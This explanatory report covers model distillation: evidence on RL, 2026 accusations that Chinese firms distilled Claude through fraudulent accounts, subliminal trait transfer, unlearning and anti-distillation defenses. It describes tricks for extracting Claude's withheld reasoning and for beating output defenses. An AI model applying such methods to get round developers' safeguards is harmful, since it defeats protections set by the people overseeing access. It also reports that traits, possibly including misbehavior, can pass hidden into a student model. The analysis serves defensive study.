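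A small amount of help from a teacher may also be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they measured the model's abilities, picked 20 problems at the edge of those abilities, trained the model on a teacher's solutions and then used RL. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The researchers also chose RL problems of suitable difficulty in each round, so some of the gain may not have come from the teacher.

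Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the dispute. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RL and found no change in how it internally represented arithmetic mistakes. They agree with Yue and colleagues, although pass@256 rose slightly in their own test. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end.

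Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can make simple steps reliable enough for a model to combine them into solutions it could not previously reach. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The user now has a model that can solve the problem, though a critic could call this greater reliability rather than a new skill. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, which would remove lucky guesses from the scores of both the base model and the RL-trained model.

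*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved but suggests that RL may add abilities near the edge of what a model can already do. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so we can conclude little about the limits of much larger RL runs. A teacher seems most useful to a successor on problems that the successor would almost never solve alone.

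### What a developer has to rebuild

A teacher's answers don't include the raw data behind them, the prompts and environments used to train it, the verifiers that scored it, or its failed attempts. An environment is a setting where a model can practise a task over many steps, such as a copy of a software project with tools for editing and running the code.

Failed attempts are the easiest to replace, because the student produces its own as soon as it starts practising. The developer pays to generate them, and the student needs a verifier or the teacher's token probabilities to learn from them. The original developer's failed experiments are harder to replace, because a finished model's answers don't show which training methods failed. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

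Verifiers are cheap when a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. For other tasks, the developer can use the teacher to grade the student, but the teacher will probably miss mistakes that it would make itself. Grading with the teacher can also be expensive. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese developers could not afford to use the strongest closed models as graders throughout RL.

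According to Lambert, a dataset for training on a teacher's answers contains around a million prompts, and getting those prompts is now often the hardest part, especially when they come with carefully designed environments for later RL. A model can write prompts, but the developer still has to decide which subjects they should cover and check that the tasks can be solved. After training on the answers, the developer also has to generate and filter more examples and run extensive RL.

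Raw data is the hardest thing to recover through the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that for a weak starting model to match ChatGPT broadly, it would need a set of answers much closer in size to a pretraining dataset. For public facts, collecting the original text again is usually better, and it also avoids the teacher's gaps and mistakes. For facts from private data, the developer has to find the right questions to ask the teacher. If the teacher didn't retain a fact, the developer needs the data itself or another source.

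## How much have rival developers gained by distilling leading models?

In 2026, American AI companies and the US government repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models without permission. The accusations contain a lot of detail about how much text these developers collected, but very little about how much that text improved their models.

### Accusations and replies

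In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also complained of distillation that month, though the attack Google described involved only 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

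The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat intelligence report that describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
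| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. But the periods differ a lot in length, and DeepSeek's daily traffic was about half of Alibaba's.

Several of these companies tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the code that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. Both also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models'. SenseTime, one of the two companies without a count, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

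On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory about distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' AI strategy.

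China's government rejected the charge. The day after the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Mao had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in an April White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

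The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer, which Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the US of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies. Anthropic and the agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms.

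Alibaba, one of the companies accused of distillation, denied a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP.

### Do the release dates fit?

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, shows that DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the models on the list did not exist by January 2025.

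| Released | American models on the list | DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |

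Of these ten models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to teach the original V3 or R1. The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product name. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, which was available in time, but the second probably means GPT-4.1 nano, which came out too late.

The agencies may have meant later versions. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1, which could have learned from Claude 3.7, and the company kept improving V3 until the end of that year. But this reading creates another problem, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended.

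None of this rules out wrongdoing by DeepSeek. Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused it of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects. The timing is consistent with the accusation because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was already available, although o1 isn't on the agencies' list.

The list for Moonshot is odd too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and it names one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may well have good evidence that they can't publish, but whoever compiled these lists doesn't seem to have checked them carefully.

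Moonshot has been accused of extracting "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out around June 9, 2026, judging by the figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on July 16 (Tunguz, 2026). In August, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given this timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

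Moonshot could certainly have collected the data in five weeks, given that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, but using it in that time would have been harder. Developers normally train on a teacher's answers early in post-training (everything that follows pretraining) and then spend much longer on RL, so text that arrived in the last few weeks could have influenced only the final adjustments.

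Anthropic's September report also fits Lambert's view better than the agencies'. It says the campaigns it traced targeted Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or its more restricted relative, Mythos. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. The agencies could have seen traffic that Anthropic did not recognise as Moonshot's, but they don't explain why their account differs from Anthropic's.

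K3's performance isn't evidence that it was distilled from Fable 5 either. By Raschka's measure, a closed model had reached K3's score 95 days before K3's weights came out, which was well before Fable 5 was released. The agencies' claim that GPT-4o data helped train the earlier Kimi K2 is easier to believe, since GPT-4o had been available for more than a year by then.

### What RL does after the first lesson

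Lambert thinks distilled text improves a model less than it used to. Before developers scaled up RL, training on a teacher's answers provided a large part of the improvement over the pretrained model. Now it mostly gives the model an initial sense of how to approach a kind of problem, and RL on the model's own attempts provides much of the remaining improvement.

Lambert expects the first lesson to help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind. One example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American models have a large lead. Even then, the strongest model may not be the best teacher. The open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo have both had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. If open-weight models are good enough as teachers, a Chinese company may not need Claude.

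Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, made a similar argument in June 2026. RL needs some successes to start from, which a developer can get from distilled reasoning or, with more compute, by rejection sampling from its own model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without either. Millidge thinks the main difficulties in RL are building varied environments that a model can't cheat and coping with unreliable verifiers.

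Millidge also points out that Western companies copy from people, paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts instead.

Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, reported that China has no data-vendor industry comparable to that of the United States. One team had tried local vendors and found their work too poor to use. Interconnected still expected a cutoff to cause only a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because developers inside large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi weaken the claim that large companies depend less on distillation. If Alibaba ran the largest campaign, it evidently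 still wanted Claude's reasoning despite its size.

The success of the smaller models distilled from R1, which learned by imitation alone, also suggests that initial training on a teacher's answers can help a lot. But R1 was much stronger than those models. A company whose best model is only a few months behind Claude has less to gain from each of Claude's answers, so the R1 results probably overstate how much distillation helps a model like Kimi K3.

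### Reasons to think the effect is large

The agencies state that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. The figure does cover only part of V3's development, but the agencies don't estimate how much time or money distillation saved.

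Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it said its own research had found that distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is the most relevant evidence for its claim, since Anthropic can run the experiment itself. But its report gives no scores, model sizes or numbers of exchanges. Outsiders have good reason to want those figures, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips.

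The amount of text is at least large enough to matter. In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seemed too few to noticeably affect its next model.

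That judgement of DeepSeek is now out of date, because it made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This must be far more than Alibaba could train on, because coding agents resend the whole conversation at every step, so the same text gets counted many times, and companies made some exchanges for other purposes, such as tidying up text they had already collected. But even 1% of that total would be 15 to 38 billion tokens, about as much as Olmo 3's whole set.

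Distillation also helps developers that have money but can't buy enough chips, because they can pay for a closed model's answers, which are generated on someone else's chips. Interconnects calls this a shortcut to more compute and expects that Chinese developers have become very good at it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If distillation makes broad training several times more efficient, as Epoch AI tentatively estimates, it could make up for a good part of this sevenfold difference. However, that estimate comes mostly from companies that distilled their own models, with full access to the teacher.

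The September report also weakens the argument that Chinese companies have to do RL by themselves. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments and research new model designs. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and grade other models' answers. Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from saved coding sessions, to produce material for both RL and imitation. These tasks are close to what Millidge considers the real difficulties. Some of this help isn't strictly distillation, because the student doesn't train on Claude's answers. But a company that lost access to Claude would also lose this help, so a cutoff could set it back by more than it gained from distillation alone.

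SCSP also argues that the effect is large, but its chart of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't straightforwardly support that. The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during it.

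That is the opposite of what we would expect if distillation were the main cause. It isn't proof, because American companies were scaling up RL in 2025 and might have pulled much further ahead if Chinese companies hadn't distilled their models. Chinese companies may also have started distilling earlier than the agencies know. SCSP itself accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

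### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

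Other measurements give longer lags, especially for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in that field. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

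| Source | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some of the apparent closeness may therefore come from tuning models to well-known tests. All of these figures leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

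Even a perfect measurement of the lag couldn't show how much distillation shortened it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's observed lag is three months. Without distilled text, the lag might have been five months, or it might have been only a week longer than observed, so distillation could have saved Moonshot two months or just a week. Telling these cases apart would require training the same model with and without the distilled text, and only the developers have the data to do that.

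The lag also changes when the follower does nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed. If the leading companies slow down or delay a release, the followers will seem to catch up, whether or not they have improved their methods.

Amazon isn't among the accused companies, and its model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. That difference may not be due to distillation, because the two companies differ in many other ways. An older comparison points in the other direction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, before the campaigns that the agencies describe, was only 71 days behind at its release, while DeepSeek's R1, which the agencies say depended on distillation, was 130 days behind. Published research, good engineers and a large budget can all shorten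 a lag, and a shortage of chips can lengthen it.

### Can a follower overtake?

Many of the student models described so far have passed their teachers, and RL in particular can take a model beyond the answers it started from. Interconnected suggests that an American company might even want to allow some distillation, but it bases this on the mistaken premise that a student can never become more capable than its teacher. Lambert, who doubts that distillation is crucial, also rejects the idea that it means Chinese models must stay behind, though he thinks they are unlikely to pass the leading American ones.

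The main obstacle is timing, because the leader is already working on its next model while the follower learns from the last one. To overtake the leader, the follower has to improve on what it copied by more than the leader improves in the same period. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it roughly equalled the two-month-old Fable 5.1. By December 3, Fable 5.2 had reached 368 points on the same index, 31 more than Kimi. A company that had copied Fable 5.1 perfectly would still have needed to gain about 31 points on its own to catch up.

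The leader has other advantages. It can use its unreleased models to teach their successors, while a follower can use only the models on sale. It may also be able to improve its models by RL directly on user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as the first clear technical area where closed models could pull away from open ones. Chinese companies have users too, but Moonshot gets feedback on Kimi's mistakes, and a rival can't buy the feedback that Anthropic gets on Claude.

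In another essay, Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A follower therefore has a better chance of overtaking the leader on a task that has stopped changing. If a program can also check the answers, the follower can learn the basics from the leader's model and then keep improving through reinforcement learning without further help from it.

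## Can a developer control what another model learns from its own?

A developer that trains a successor on its own model's outputs wants to pass on the model's skills without its faults. If it also sells access to the model, it wants customers to use the answers without training rival models on them. It has far more control over what its successor learns than over what rivals learn, because it chooses the successor's teacher, training text and training method. Even so, it can't always predict what the successor will learn.

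### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even after unwanted material has been removed from the teacher's text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they gave a model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although its training data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

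Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have only two weights, *a* and *b*, and start with the same values. Each model's preference for cats is *a* + *b*, and its preference for the number 7 is *a*. Training the teacher to like cats raises both weights by 0.1, which raises its preference for cats by 0.2 and, as a side effect, its preference for 7 by 0.1. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's preference for 7. This raises the student's *a* by 0.1, so its preference for cats also rises by 0.1, half as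 much as the teacher's.

The same reasoning works for larger networks if the changes are small. If *d* is the change in the teacher's weights, and *J* is the matrix that converts changes in weights into changes in output on the training text, the teacher's output shifts by *Jd*. If the student minimises its squared difference from the teacher, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

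Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. This suggested that a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a teacher that started from different weights than the student.

### Traits that pass between different models

Tang and colleagues tested that idea on small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ in only one respect, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. They trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, then trained students on the teachers' filtered number lists and control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and how far those students were above their own controls.

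| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
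| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture, but the effect is usually much smaller. The medians overstate the effect because they exclude students that didn't beat every control. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined, though training caused little such decline in OLMo.

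On-policy distillation passed traits on more consistently. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though the researchers screened the students' text for mentions of bears. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did. Large developers use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models, so they have reason to check whether traits are passing between them this way.

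Screening the text was not enough because the teacher still assigned probabilities to animal names that didn't appear in it. In one version of the method, the researchers also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. This sharply reduced transfer within the same model and left almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. A developer can therefore remove much of the signal for a trait it knows to look for, but not for one it hasn't noticed.

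In number lists, part of the signal is how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists by drawing every number at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the order probably matters more there.

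Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that brings out the trait. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to a model did not make it prefer those animals, and students did not learn those preferences either. The vectors are partly specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

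For a developer, the more pressing problem is that testing the teacher doesn't show how much of a trait it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but the first passed on much less of the bias. Testing one student may not show much either, because some models pass on traits well but acquire them poorly, and others do the reverse. The student may also change in ways the developer isn't testing for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers cities, animals and colours, reports that related traits often increased more in the student than the trait the teacher had.

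These experiments all involve harmless preferences, mostly in small models, and don't show that a complicated goal would pass on the same way. But at least one developer already takes the possibility seriously. Because of a bug, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave, when it meant only to train the model to report misbehavior. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the mistake. Subliminal learning was among the company's worries, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

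### Leaving unwanted knowledge behind

Distillation can also keep knowledge out of a successor. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing knowledge or abilities they want it to lose, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Researchers call this unlearning. It usually hides the knowledge or abilities without removing them, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring them back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something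 that its outputs no longer showed.

A network trained from random weights to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so it had copied the behavior without the hidden knowledge.

In practice, a developer doesn't have a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a new network of the same design. They did the same with an arithmetic model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They then tried to restore the lost abilities with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates, and judged each model by the most successful attempt. The distilled models resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data.

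The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. The best arithmetic teacher still solved 80% of the problems it was meant to remain able to solve, and only 1.3% of those it was meant to unlearn. The worst solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant.

Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

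student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

and then distills the undamaged teacher into it. At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy, and at α = 1 nothing of the teacher's weights remains. Larger values of α made the lost ability harder to restore but also made the repair take longer. In the language tests, even α = 0.2 noticeably improved resistance, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

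At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. But that compute is measured in training steps. If each step covers the same amount of text, the teacher's predictions add about a third to the compute, which raises the total to 80–107% of retraining. The saving in labelling is more certain, because a developer has to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it. Unlearning first adds little work for a developer that already planned to distill its model.

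Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons. It made the knowledge harder to restore in all their tests, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods had a similar trade-off here. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining.

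Subliminal learning shows that a student can learn things its training text never mentions, but it doesn't contradict these results. Tang and colleagues' teachers still had their preferences and showed them when tested, whereas a teacher that has unlearned Korean predicts Korean text badly, so its outputs contain little Korean for a student to copy. The theorem about shared starting weights gives more reason for concern about UNDO with a small α, because that student keeps much of its teacher's weights. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that such students relearned fastest.

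Even after Korean has been completely removed from a model, anyone with the weights and enough Korean text can still teach it the language, but they have to start almost from the beginning.

### Why useful answers are hard to protect

A developer has much less control over outsiders, who choose their own student model, prompts and training method. It controls only its model's answers and who receives them. Since the distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026, developers of closed models have tried to make their models' answers less useful for training.

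Control is difficult because customers and rivals often want the same output. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a rival may want for training a model. Leaving out steps makes the proof less useful to both. According to Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), distillers also ask a model to explain in detail how it grades other models' answers, but people have harmless reasons to use such methods too.

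### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning that comes before an answer is the easiest part for developers to withhold, because many customers need only the answer. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models on Amazon's cloud service return no reasoning text by default, but customers can request a summary from the models that provide one. Claude Fable 5 also summarises the remarks it makes between tool calls, such as "Let me check that file next", and customers can't turn this off.

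Anthropic tested these measures by fine-tuning student models on transcripts of real use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), an account of the company's own report, gives no figures but reports that the students gained clearly less in programming and cybersecurity, with mixed results in biology. Anthropic described the protection as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

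Anthropic's test may also overstate the benefit because, according to Javaheri and colleagues, it measured the students straight after distillation, before the RL that usually follows. They found that students without access to the full reasoning did worse at first, but RL closed almost the whole gap. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the gap might be harder to close on longer tasks.

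Ordinary users lose a way to check the model's work. A programmer who can't see why an agent changed a file may notice a misunderstanding only after the agent has finished.

### Making answers worse to learn from

A developer could instead show the reasoning but alter it so that students learn badly from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this while the teacher writes. The developer doesn't know what student a rival will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, and proceeds as follows:

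1. Choose a task that students should not learn, and work out which small change in the stand-in's weights would make it worse at that task.
2. Keep two copies of the stand-in, one unchanged and one with the harmful change.
3. For each possible next token, subtract the log-probability that the unchanged copy gives it from the one the worsened copy gives it, and divide by the size of the change. The result is Δ.
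4. Add λ × Δ to the teacher's own log-probability for the token (after dividing that by the sampling temperature), and sample from the adjusted probabilities.

A high Δ means the worsened copy is more likely to write that token, so learning to write it would push a similar student towards the worsened version. λ sets how much the teacher favours such tokens. Suppose the teacher gives the better of two steps a probability of 80% and the other 20%. If λ × Δ is −0.35 for the better step and +0.35 for the other, the odds fall from 4:1 to about 2:1, and the teacher takes the better step only 67% of the time.

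Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen stand-in and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The teacher still solved about 70% of problems, but training on its answers left the student worse than if it had not trained on them. Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different model families.

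The method also makes the teacher much less accurate for customers. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that it reduces the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. Few customers would accept a 20% loss if a competitor sold undamaged answers. The developer also has to run both copies of the stand-in for every token. In this experiment, that added more than three-quarters to the teacher's computation, though it would add proportionally little for a much larger teacher.

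The benefit also depends on what the rival does with the text it collects. Libon and colleagues found that even simple cleaning of the text made the student significantly more accurate. They argue that a claim about any such defense means little unless it specifies how many prompts and queries a distiller has and what the interface allows.

RL weakens the defense further. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on answers from teachers whose accuracy the method had cut by 10%, 30% or 86%. After RL, the students of the first two teachers scored almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained by RL alone. Only the third teacher's answers still hurt its student after RL, and they would be too inaccurate for any customer to want.

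### Finding the distillers

Altering answers would harm ordinary customers less if the developer altered only those sent to suspected distillers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told companies to "subtly alter" their responses to such users. The agencies didn't report how much this would affect a student model.

To do this, the developer has to recognise distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look suspicious. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for such patterns and shares technical clues with other companies. The security agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance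 and for subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business.

Even an accurate detector can flag more ordinary customers than distillers. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of ordinary accounts. It would flag 99 distillers and about 1,000 ordinary customers. Customers can complain if the developer blocks their accounts, but if it secretly gives them worse answers instead, they may never find out why their work went wrong.

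In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says that users can see Fable 5's interventions against distillation, unlike its limits on help with developing advanced language models. But Libon and colleagues also report that leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a defense that secretly adds descriptions of fake tools to some sessions. No one has published measurements of how much either kind of intervention reduces what students learn.

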